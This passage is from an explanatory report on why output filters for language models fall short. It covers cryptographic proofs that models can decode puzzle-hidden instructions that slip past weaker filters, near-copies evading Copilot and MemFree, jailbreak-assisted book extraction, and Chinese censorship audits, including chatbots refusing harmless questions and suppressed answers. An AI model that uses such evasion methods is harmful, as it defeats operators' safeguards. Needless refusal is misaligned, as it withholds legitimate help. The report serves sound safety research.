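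This would be very slow for long texts. A page of 3,000 characters, at seven bits each, would take 21,000 answers, and the model would have to work from the same hidden page every time. Limiting the number of questions would make extracting a page impractical, but would do little about the prize draw. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of relying on ever better classifiers.

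### Filters with less computing power than the model

The encoding argument relies on information that the reader has and the filter lacks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) requires only a difference in computing power. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set number of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

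In one standard version, the solver receives a number *r* and the product *n* of two secret primes, and must square *r* *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. For *r* = 2, *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16 directly. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody is known to be able to find them from *n* in a reasonable time.

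Ball and colleagues' main theorem is that for any source of varied innocent prompts, there is a model, and a way of generating harmful prompts for it, such that no prompt filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. To recover the harmful instruction, the model must solve a puzzle hidden in apparently random choices among natural wordings. The model has time to solve it and follow the instruction, but the filter does not. The innocent prompts must be varied because otherwise there would be no choices of wording in which to hide the puzzle.

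The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but cryptographers have studied the underlying problem for decades without finding a fast solution. The gap in computing power is also realistic, since Anthropic's final system adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

The choice of model is more artificial. The theorem shows that some model has this weakness, and the one in the proof searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a good reason to look for such behaviour in real models, but it isn't evidence that the bank's model has it. The theorem does rule out a filter that uses little compute and that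 an outsider could attach to any model, without inspecting its internals, and trust completely.

If the filter has as much computing power as the model, it can solve the puzzle too, and the theorem no longer applies. Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would align such a filter, and why the operator would not use it in place of the untrusted model. Part of the answer may be that a filter only has to judge, so developers can train it for that alone. But if the model and the attacker share a secret key, a related theorem shows that they can defeat any filter that runs in a feasible amount of time, even one with as much computing power as the model.

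Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude in the published version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that filtering takes about as much computing power as the model itself. This goes further than the theorem. If the model needs about *t* steps, the theorem rules out filters that take far fewer than *t*^*ε* steps, where *ε* is some unspecified number between 0 and 1. If *t* is a million, ignoring constants, *t*^*ε* is 1,000 when *ε* is 0.5 and about 250,000 when *ε* is 0.9. The theorem does not rule out filters that take between *t*^*ε* and a million steps.

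### When harm is hard to recognise

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters in settings where it is hard to judge whether an output is harmful, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They show that for any model there is a second model, and a measure of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

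Here the harm depends on the puzzle's solution, which takes far more effort to find than the model needs to make the puzzle. A filter would therefore have to be as strong as whoever or whatever acts on the output, not just as strong as the model. Unlike in Glukhov and colleagues' argument, the user and the model don't need to share a code, because the user can solve the puzzle by spending more time on it.

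*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the proof has to keep the measure of harm separate from the filter, because a measure that the filter could compute would itself be a filter. Ball and colleagues also choose the measure to suit the proof. They show that undetectable harm is possible, but not that fraud or weapons instructions are examples of it. They agree that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

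*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) tries to avoid these results by combining the probabilities that several models give to an output, instead of inspecting the output itself. It presents the method as an addition to other safety training.

### A list of approved answers

Glukhov and colleagues allow one exception, an allowlist of complete outputs. The provider writes a fairly small set of templates with slots for details, such as a summary saying that a named sender requests a meeting on a given date. A language model chooses among the templates but can't write new ones. It may choose badly, but people can check every template in advance.

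This makes encoding much harder, because the encoded form of an unknown forbidden text would have to match an approved template by chance. The slots need separate protection, because if the bank approves "Your transfer to [name] failed" and allows any text as the name, the slot can carry any message. Glukhov and colleagues suggest storing the slots' contents separately, then either checking them or passing them directly to other software.

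The choice of template can still convey information, just as "yes" and "no" can. With 1,000 templates, each reply can carry almost ten bits. The provider can prevent users from exploiting this by restricting the questions too. If a bank approves 200 questions and each always gets the same answer, it can replace the language model with a table of 200 answers. The bank can easily check each answer, but checking what customers could learn by combining them is harder, since even three questions can be asked in 8 million possible sequences.

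Such a table is far less useful than a language model. Suppose it covered 80% of the 9,900 harmless replies that the bank's assistant now writes each week. The other 1,980 would be lost, probably including many replies to the unusual problems for which customers most need help. The bank could use approved answers for payments and let a model write freely about everything else, if that model had no access to customers' accounts. That would protect the account numbers, but the model could still reveal dangerous knowledge it had acquired in training.

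## Filters that block verbatim copying

Language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes reproduce them. Developers want to prevent this when the text contains private details or belongs to somebody else. Whether a passage invades someone's privacy or infringes copyright depends on more than its characters, but a filter can check whether it repeats a long passage from the training data by comparing characters alone. The proofs about meaning therefore don't rule out a perfect filter against verbatim copying. One research filter has come very close, although the model behind it still wrote passages that any reader would recognise as copies.

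### Copilot's setting for public code

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, offers an AI assistant called Copilot that suggests code as they work. Public code often has a licence with conditions, such as crediting the author. In June 2022, GitHub introduced an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022).

Salva's *How GitHub Copilot handles data* explains that the filter removes all spaces and tabs from a suggestion and compares it with an index of the public code on GitHub. If they match, Copilot discards the suggestion and moves to the next one in the queue. About 1% of suggestions match, mostly when Copilot has little context, such as at the start of a new file. A false block is therefore rare and does little to disrupt the programmer's work.

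GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, so a copy of last week's code could pass. The index also leaves out private code and anything stored on other sites. According to the settings page, GitHub also withholds a "near match", but it doesn't specify how near, and the block works in "most" Copilot products.

The exceptions include some of the most autonomous products. GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot's cloud agent, its command-line tool and its app builder, Spark, may all produce code that matches public code even when the customer has chosen "Block". The cloud agent records the matches in its log, with links to the source. Spark gives no references, so a company that blocks matching suggestions but uses Spark for its programming could receive matching code without noticing.

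Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, tested Copilot's setting for blocking verbatim copying on a famous function from the video game Quake. Copilot stopped before completing the function when given its original opening, but when they made superficial changes to the opening, it wrote out the whole function in a form just different enough to pass the filter.

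Copilot also produced near-copies from unaltered prompts. When the researchers gave it the beginnings of passages that occur many times in public data, it continued them with changed capitals, small errors or different spacing. The different spacing was unexpected because, according to GitHub's documentation, the filter ignored spacing. GitHub had not published the exact mechanism, so outsiders could discover the discrepancy only by testing and could only guess at its cause.

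### Checking every token

Ippolito and colleagues built their own filter, MemFree, so they could study the problem without depending on a secret one, and applied it to models with public training data. They decided against checking only finished replies because a model that assigns very high probability to a memorised passage may write it again at every new attempt and never produce an acceptable reply. A reply that copies several sentences and then departs from the original would also pass a check that only looks for matches to the whole reply.

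MemFree instead intervenes while the model is writing:

1. MemFree takes the model's most likely next token and joins it to the nine tokens before it.
2. It looks up this ten-token sequence in a list of sequences from the training data.
3. If the sequence is on the list, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and tries the next most likely one.
4. If the sequence is not on the list, the model writes the token and the process starts again.

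If the list contained every ten-token sequence in the training data, the model could never add a token that completed one of them, whatever the prompt. Few language model filters can offer such a strong guarantee.

The guarantee that no listed sequence appears still allows most of a passage to be copied, as a smaller example shows. Suppose the rule uses four words instead of ten tokens, and the list covers the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times". After "It was the", the model proposes "best", which would complete a listed sequence, so it has to write "finest" instead. It continues with "of times, it", but "was" would complete "of times, it was", so it writes "seemed". At the end, "times" would complete "the worst of times", so it writes "days". The resulting sentence, "It was the finest of times, it seemed the worst of days", contains no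 listed sequence, but nine of its twelve words are Dickens's and are in their original positions.

A filter that blocks copied sequences of ten tokens requires even fewer changes. Changing one token in every ten is enough, so a 50-token passage can pass with five changes and keep 90% of its original tokens.

### How a Bloom filter stores the list

A language model's training data contains billions of different ten-token sequences, and MemFree has to check its list at every token. It therefore represents the list with a Bloom filter, a compact record that can be used to test whether a sequence is on the list without storing the sequence itself. A Bloom filter consists of a row of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions, which are formulas that turn any text into a position in the row. To add a sequence, the program calculates its positions and sets the bits there to 1. To look up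 a sequence, it calculates the positions again and checks whether all those bits are 1.

Suppose the row has twelve bits and there are two hash functions. The functions map "It was the best" to positions 3 and 8, and "was the best of" to positions 5 and 11. After the program adds both phrases, bits 3, 5, 8 and 11 are 1 and the rest are 0.

| Phrase looked up | Positions | Bits there | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
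| It was the best | 3 and 8 | 1 and 1 | block |
| It was the finest | 5 and 9 | 1 and 0 | pass |
| We met at noon | 3 and 11 | 1 and 1 | false block |

A listed phrase always maps to the same bit positions, and the program never changes a 1 back to a 0, so it never misses a phrase on the list. It wrongly matched "We met at noon", which was not on the list, because two listed phrases happened to set both of its bits to 1.

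A longer row makes such accidents rarer. For *N* sequences and a false-block rate *f*, the row needs this many bits:

*m* = −*N* × ln(*f*) / (ln 2)²

At the 1% false-block rate that Ippolito and colleagues used, a Bloom filter needs about 9.6 bits for each sequence and seven hash functions. A filter for all the ten-token sequences in their training data would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. They listed only sequences that occurred at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text, which reduced the filter to 1.6 gigabytes. If both figures assume the same false-block rate, the list held about 1.3 billion sequences, or 4% of the total. Ten thousand lookups took a twentieth of a second on one processor core.

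The 1% false-positive rate applies to each lookup, so a 50-token reply has about a 40% chance of at least one accidental block (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The usual effect is only a different choice of word.

### Four exact copies and many near-copies

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. The researchers took 30,000 passages from the Pile, some repeated in it much more often than others. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of each passage and compared the next 50 tokens it wrote with the original.

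The largest model continued more than 12,000 of the passages exactly without MemFree, and four with it. The filter blocked every sequence on its list, but these four were not on it because they had occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile.

The researchers also measured similarity by BLEU score, which reflects how many sequences of one to four words two texts share and ranges from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical texts. Without MemFree, larger models wrote continuations closer to the original. With it, the average score was around 0.6 at every model size. This was a significant reduction for heavily repeated passages, but texts that score 0.6 still share a lot of wording. In the examples the researchers read, every continuation that scored above 0.75 was unmistakably memorised, as were some with lower scores.

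Nobody was trying to get past the filter in this experiment. The prompts were unaltered passages from the Pile, and the model had not learned to evade MemFree, as some models learn to pass a check during training. The near-copies arose because a model's second most likely token often means the same as its most likely one. When MemFree blocked "claim", the model wrote "claims", and when it blocked "Quarter", the model wrote "quarter". The model also misspelled "Wildlife" as "Wildife" in the name of the California Department of Fish and Wildlife. Most continuations needed fewer than five such changes. Unlike the reader in the encoding argument, a reader of these texts needs no code to recover the original.

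The changes didn't always protect private details either. In one example, MemFree forced the model to alter the web code around an email address, but the address came out intact. Copilot has a separate check that, according to Salva, cuts off replies containing email addresses or passwords written into code.

Some near-copies are harmless. Many of the closest ones were lists of numbers or repetitive text, which nobody is likely to claim rights over. Ippolito and colleagues also warn that their 0.75 threshold could label some innocent text as memorised. Even so, an auditor who counted only exact copies would report that MemFree had reduced copying by a factor of 3,000, while the average similarity of 0.6 suggests a much smaller reduction. Exact matching can also understate copying by models with no filter, where the researchers found up to twice as many memorised passages when they included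 near-copies.

### Names of laws and other false blocks

A ten-token rule also blocks text that nobody minds a model repeating. Ippolito and colleagues note that it blocks the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog. Requiring a longer match would allow such phrases but also let longer copied passages through.

MemFree can interfere with correct answers, because some contain a sequence on its blocklist. Among the reference answers that come with standard language tests, 89% of the summaries of American bills contained one. One of the sequences included the name of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which a summary has to give correctly. MemFree makes the model write something else rather than withholding the summary, so the summary could give the wrong name.

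The rule is also stricter in some languages than in others. GPT-Neo's tokens suit English, so a word in another language often takes several of them, and ten tokens may cover only a few words. In one Russian test, 43% of the ten-token sequences were on the list, compared with 5% in its English counterpart. These are worst-case figures because they assume a perfect answer must repeat the reference text exactly. The researchers suggest leaving legal documents and Wikipedia off the list, which would avoid many false blocks but remove the guarantee against verbatim copying for those texts.

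### Rewriting long quotations

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes BloomScrub, which checks a reply after the model has finished it. A program looks up every 25-character sequence of the reply in a Bloom filter of copyrighted text. It ignores differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, so some of the changes that got near-copies past Copilot's filter would not work against it. Consecutive hits count as one quotation, so 26 hits in a row, each starting one character after the last, make a quotation of 25 + 26 − 1 = 50 characters.

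If the longest quotation in a reply reaches a set limit, a language model receives the reply and a list of its quotations, then rewrites the reply to remove them. The program then checks the new version, and this can repeat several times. If a long quotation still remains, the system can refuse to answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub on two collections of news articles. They gave a model the first 200 tokens of each article and compared its continuation with the real one.

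| Method | Longest copy, first collection (characters) | Longest copy, second collection (characters) | Score on factual questions, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 | 314 | 27.7% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 542 | 575 | 27.4% |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 25.8% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 | 27.7% |

Instructions did not help prevent the worst cases. BloomScrub did best on both collections without losing accuracy on factual questions, but another method scored better on a combined measure of average similarity in the second collection.

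BloomScrub certifies that no reply will contain a quotation from the listed texts longer than the limit. The certificate holds only if the operator switches on the option to refuse, since rewriting alone may fail. It doesn't cover unlisted texts or paraphrases, which the rewriting step produces on purpose. A reply could therefore paraphrase a copyrighted article sentence by sentence and still satisfy the certificate. Zhang and colleagues accept that preventing long quotations is only a first step towards avoiding infringement.

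### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial models have several safeguards against copying, including training to refuse and sometimes output filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested how well these safeguards worked together on four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers tried to extract thirteen books, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States.

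| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage (words) | Jailbreak necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | yes |

The Gemini run cost $2.44, while the Claude run cost about $120. Claude also reproduced nearly all of another copyrighted book and two public-domain books. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue its opening.

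These are the study's most striking results; most runs yielded 10% of a book or less. The researchers mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised. They also used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the companies' safeguards. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The study shows that the combined safeguards of several companies failed to stop long, nearly exact copies, which should be among the easiest to detect. It can't show how well any output filter worked, because an outsider who sees a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model's own training, a check on the prompt or a check on the reply.

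Ahmed and colleagues measured copying with a fixed rule that allows small differences. Their program finds runs of words that appear in both the book and the output, joins runs separated by only a few words, and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. This rule would catch many near-copies that MemFree lets through, and anyone with both texts can repeat the calculation. But the researchers already knew which book to compare with each output. A filter would have to search every protected book while the customer waited, and someone would still have to decide how much difference to allow.

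### What copyright law treats as a copy

Zhang and colleagues note that in the United States, the greatest legal risk under copyright law comes from output that is "substantially similar" to a protected work, which can include text with many changed words. American copyright law also doesn't generally protect facts, and it permits some copying as fair use. A filter that looks for exact matches can therefore block lawful text, such as the name of a statute, and let through unlawful text, such as a lightly edited chapter.

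American courts have not yet had to say much about where that boundary lies for language models. Ahmed and colleagues report that the judgments in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025) and *Kadrey v. Meta* both found that training a language model on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the authors had not brought compelling evidence that the models could output infringing copies of their books, and neither ruling settles what happens when an author has such evidence.

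GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, with web search switched off. According to the Munich Regional Court's November 2025 judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the chatbot gave altered versions of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that nearly all the outputs were hallucinations, meaning text that the model had made up, rather than faithful reproductions.

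The court rejected this defence. It asked whether the creative elements of the original were recognisable in the output, and found that they were for all nine songs. The recognisable part was a 25-word chorus for one song and four lines totalling 15 words for another. The court held that both were original enough for protection, and that the invented verses around them made no difference.

Both passages are shorter than 150 characters, so a filter with Copilot's threshold would have let them through even if it had listed both songs. BloomScrub with a limit of 50 characters would have caught them, but a court could still recognise the original if the rewrite were a close paraphrase.

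The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the questions were so simple. It left open whether a user who provokes a model into copying could be responsible instead. On that reasoning, the copies that Ahmed and colleagues obtained from Gemini and Grok without a jailbreak could be more of a problem for the companies than the copies obtained from Claude with one.

In the case, GEMA argued that OpenAI influenced the outputs partly by choosing whether to install filters. OpenAI replied that it had many measures against reproducing training text but could not prevent it completely. The judgment's statement of facts likewise states that researchers have found no method that always stops a model from generating such text or keeps it from reaching the user. LG München I nevertheless ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in whole, in part or in altered form, with a fine of up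 to €250,000 for each violation. A filter for exact matches could help OpenAI avoid reproducing all or part of the lyrics verbatim, but could hardly help with altered versions.

The same court ruled similarly on music. Its *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (Munich Regional Court I, 2026) ordered the AI music company Suno not to reproduce or publicly perform altered versions of five musical works and the refrain of a sixth without GEMA's consent. Even a small change in a recording's tempo or pitch can leave hardly any exact match in the data.

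The OpenAI judgment covers models as well as outputs. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court held that a model which has memorised a work is itself a reproduction of it. OpenAI has appealed. If the ruling stands, a company could infringe copyright in Germany even if its filter stopped every copy and paraphrase, because the memorised text would remain in the model.

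## Keyword lists required of Chinese chatbots

A Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets a minimum number of keywords for chatbot providers, quotas for the subjects the keywords cover and a schedule for updating them. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The companies in the copyright cases, by contrast, decided for themselves whether to install an output filter and what to put on its list.

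### Binding clauses and reference numbers

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard's main text requires providers to use keywords, classifiers and other means to detect illegal or "unhealthy" information in what users type, and to suspend service to people who keep entering it. Their models must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit such information, and answer all others. At least 90% of a sample of the model's raw output must be free of the 31 listed risks. Only the clause on models that run on the user's own device, such as a phone, requires output to be checked against keywords.

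No clause in the main text gives a number of keywords. The numbers are in an appendix marked "for reference":

| Collection | Minimum size | Quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 | 200 for each of 8 political and public-order risks, 100 for each of 9 kinds of discrimination |
| Questions for testing output | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of 14 others |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks |
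| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, history and geography |

Providers should update the keywords at least once a week and the test questions at least once a month. In an assessment, inspectors draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

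A technical document from February 2024 had the same library size, quotas and weekly updates in its main text. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), gives these numbers with the word "should", which marked a provision as recommended. Falling short of a recommended provision did not affect the overall result. On paper, then, the figure of 10,000 has never been strictly compulsory, and a commercial catalogue lists the whole of the standard *GB/T 45654-2025* as "recommended".

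In practice the standard probably carries more weight. Providers must register a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch, and 611 services had registered by November 2025. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, the standards are "not merely advisory" because providers need to meet them to get approval, and companies must maintain the 10,000 keywords. A company waiting for approval has little reason to dispute a number because it is in an appendix. CSET, however, doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

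### Public safety and political censorship

The standard's drafters say they aim to set "safety baselines" for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The standard supports the Interim Measures of 2023, China's main regulation on generative AI. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Measures as an attempt to encourage innovation while protecting privacy and public safety. The Measures also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) that the regulator's current campaign targets false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. It adds that officials had removed more than 5.61 million items and that output review had become stricter on chatbots including Doubao and Qwen.

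Critics object that much of this is political censorship. The standard's first group of risks includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image, alongside terrorism and pornography. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* says a 2024 draft focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from hate speech to criticism of the party's monopoly on power. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes AI safety in China as political control, and Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* calls information control a core design requirement. China Media Project found that a set of sample test questions, produced partly by a key body in the drafting of the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

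A keyword library can block both pornography and criticism of the government. A provider could fill a list of 10,000 entries mostly with either, and the public can't see how many entries serve each purpose because the lists are secret.

### What an inspector can check

An inspector with access to the library can count its entries, sort them by risk and check when it was last updated. These checks take little effort, and two inspectors should get the same answers, but an inspector learns little from them about how well the library works. The quotas add up to only 8 × 200 + 9 × 100 = 2,500 keywords, so the other 7,500 could be variant spellings of a few names. The keyword provisions set no limit on how many forbidden texts the library misses or how many harmless ones it blocks.

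The refusal tests measure both kinds of error, but CEIAS says the companies most likely write the questions themselves. A provider could choose harmless questions that its model readily answers, even if the model refuses many others on related subjects. The main text also suggests that providers use a bank of test questions to improve the model and then retest it. If the final assessment uses the same questions, a good score may show only that the model has learned them. Even with fair questions, a sample of 300 is rather small. A model that wrongly refuses 7% of harmless questions would meet the 5% limit about one time in ten.

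The requirement that 90% of output be acceptable applies to what the model writes before any other processing, so a provider can't meet it by adding keywords to an output filter and has to change the model. Inspectors also can't use the result to judge the filter. They check the screening of users' questions by looking for a detection mechanism in the technical documents and interviewing the monitoring staff.

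### Five chatbots in March 2025

Outsiders have to test the services themselves, as Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) did for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They ran their tests from 9 to 16 March 2025, when the 2024 document was in use but the standard had not yet taken effect. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions and translated each into English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They put all 240 versions to five chatbots, five times each, always in a new conversation. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's server, which revealed text that the server sent but the screen did not display.

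| Service | Company | Versions blocked at least once (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 (6%) |

The same national rules applied to all five companies, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many versions as Doubao. A minimum number of keywords evidently leaves providers a lot of freedom. The percentages don't show how often the services block ordinary conversations, since the experts chose questions likely to cause trouble.

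Blocks on users' questions were almost perfectly repeatable. When Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question before starting to answer, it did so in all five runs. Qwen blocked 33 versions this way. All four services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese, as well as a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a date people invented to refer to 4 June, the day of the killings, without naming it. The censors had added the substitute date to their rules, much as SpamAssassin's developers added misspellings of "Viagra" to theirs.

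Blocks on replies were far less consistent. In 349 cases, a service blocked its reply to a version at least once, but in only 29 of those did it block the reply in all five runs. Kimi blocked replies to 82 versions a total of 203 times, an average of about 2.5 of the five runs per version.

### A fixed rule on varying text

The same kind of rule could produce this difference. The researchers typed the same question each time, so a fixed rule applied to the question would always produce the same result, but the model sampled different tokens for each reply. One reply to a question about Chinese politics might mention a listed name, while the next uses only a job title.

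Suppose a share *p* of a model's possible replies to a question contain a listed term. If the five replies are independent, the chance that the filter blocks all of them is *p*⁵, and the chance that it blocks none is (1 − *p*)⁵.

| Share of replies with a listed term | All five blocked | None blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.001% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

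A perfectly consistent rule would therefore look erratic on most questions. The 29 cases out of 349 are 8%, which matches the second row, although real questions must vary widely around the average. Replies to "Who is the leader of China?" nearly always contain the same name, and DeepSeek blocked them in at least four of the five runs in every language. An auditor usually needs only one try to find a block on the question itself, but five tries would still miss a third of the reply blocks that occur one time in five.

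The figure of 29 also somewhat overstates how often users got an answer. Kimi, Baidu-Chat and DeepSeek sometimes searched the web and then blocked the exchange before writing any reply. If a service blocked the reply in three runs and stopped after the search in the other two, the study counted its reply blocks as inconsistent, even though the user never got an answer.

Ablove and colleagues found fairly direct evidence that the services check questions for keywords. Every question the services blocked at this stage contained a name, phrase or combination of terms that they also blocked on its own. A keyword list is the simplest explanation, although the researchers never saw a company's list, and a trained classifier might react to short phrases in the same way.

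Their evidence on replies is weaker because they could only prompt the model, not choose the text that the output filter checked. They infer that the filter looks for sensitive content because questions that reliably elicit such content were blocked more consistently, and because some of the terms involved also triggered the filters on questions. That is plausible, but a classifier would produce the same pattern. Some of the variation might also come from the filter itself. Ruling that out would require sending an identical reply through it several times, which only the company can easily do. Rewording got every blocked question past the filters on both questions and replies.

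### Harmless questions and deleted answers

In one test, Qwen's server correctly answered "Who is the leader of China?" with Xi Jinping's name and office, but the website then replaced the answer with a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. This looks like a false block even by the government's own criteria, since the standard lists China's political system among the subjects that models must not refuse. A rule that blocks any output containing a leader's name will block factual answers as well as insults.

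Other false blocks had less to do with politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested Chinese models on questions about companies' annual reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi. Kimi, accessed through Moonshot's own service, also refused six questions about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

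In that study's final data, 18 refusals remained out of 23,736 attempts by Chinese models, or 0.08%, far below the standard's limit of 5%. But 15 of the 18 concerned one company, Moutai, so an analyst who covers it would see a much higher refusal rate than the average.

All five services also sent part or all of a reply to the user's computer before the output filter blocked it. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked replies were on average nearly as long as complete ones. Users sometimes saw the text for a moment before it disappeared. Baidu-Chat sent whole replies and displayed only the beginning. A company could prevent this by holding each reply until the filter had checked all of it, but customers would wait longer for every answer. Outside researchers would also lose their best evidence, because they could no longer tell what the filter had removed.

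### Suppression inside the model

Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by filters outside the model. Developers can also train the model to refuse or to give the official account, which may leave the filter nothing to block. The researchers saw a few examples of this. When they asked Qwen five times why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, was dismissed, four replies cited reports of an extramarital affair and one described a normal rotation of officials. The models' own refusals were also inconsistent, occurring on average in three runs out of five, which may be why the companies add filters.

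Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to 100 conversations each. They counted refusals with their own keyword rule, which looked for words such as "sorry" in replies under 100 characters and agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time. They also measured how many replies missed every key fact.

| Models, asked in Chinese | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
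|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% | not stated separately |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% | 8% |
| Five models from outside China | 0–3% | 6–10% (OpenAI's three GPT models only) |

One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. No list of forbidden words would reliably catch this falsehood, and it would pass as an answer in a count of refusals. Not every error is censorship, since BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely inaccurate about as often as the GPT models, but DeepSeek's rate of 22% is harder to explain as ordinary error.

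The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that weaker technology was not the main cause. Language made less difference than the country of origin. Pan and Xu stress that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. They also reached the models through programming interfaces, where a company may run a filter too, so a refusal in their data could come from the filter or the model.

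Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for suppression between DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and its answer. The model writes out intermediate reasoning before it replies, and the programming interface returns both texts. In February and March 2025 they asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. For each topic they calculated:

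relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error or an empty reply. Another 72 (about 11%) scored zero because the reasoning discussed the topic but the answer contained none of its words. None of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics had either result. An auditor who counted only outright refusals would have found 12 of the 84 cases of suppression.

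A keyword check on output would pass most of the 72 answers because they don't contain the sensitive words. Missing words are a crude measure, since an answer could discuss a topic in other words, but Qiu and colleagues describe these answers as irrelevant to the question. They can't tell at which stage the words disappeared. Training could have taught the model to change the subject, or DeepSeek could have run another check between the reasoning and the answer.

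Researchers can remove this uncertainty when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, because they can then run the model on their own computers without the company's filters. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen models this way. The published version of Qwen3-8B censored 74% of a set of adversarial prompts, so much of the suppression must be in the model. A newer one, Qwen3.5-4B, refused none of the prompts about the Communist Party, but its answers received the study's maximum score for following the official line. Qwen models seem to be censored by filters as well as by training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports server errors from Qwen3 Max on sensitive prompts, which suggests that a filter stopped them before they reached the model.

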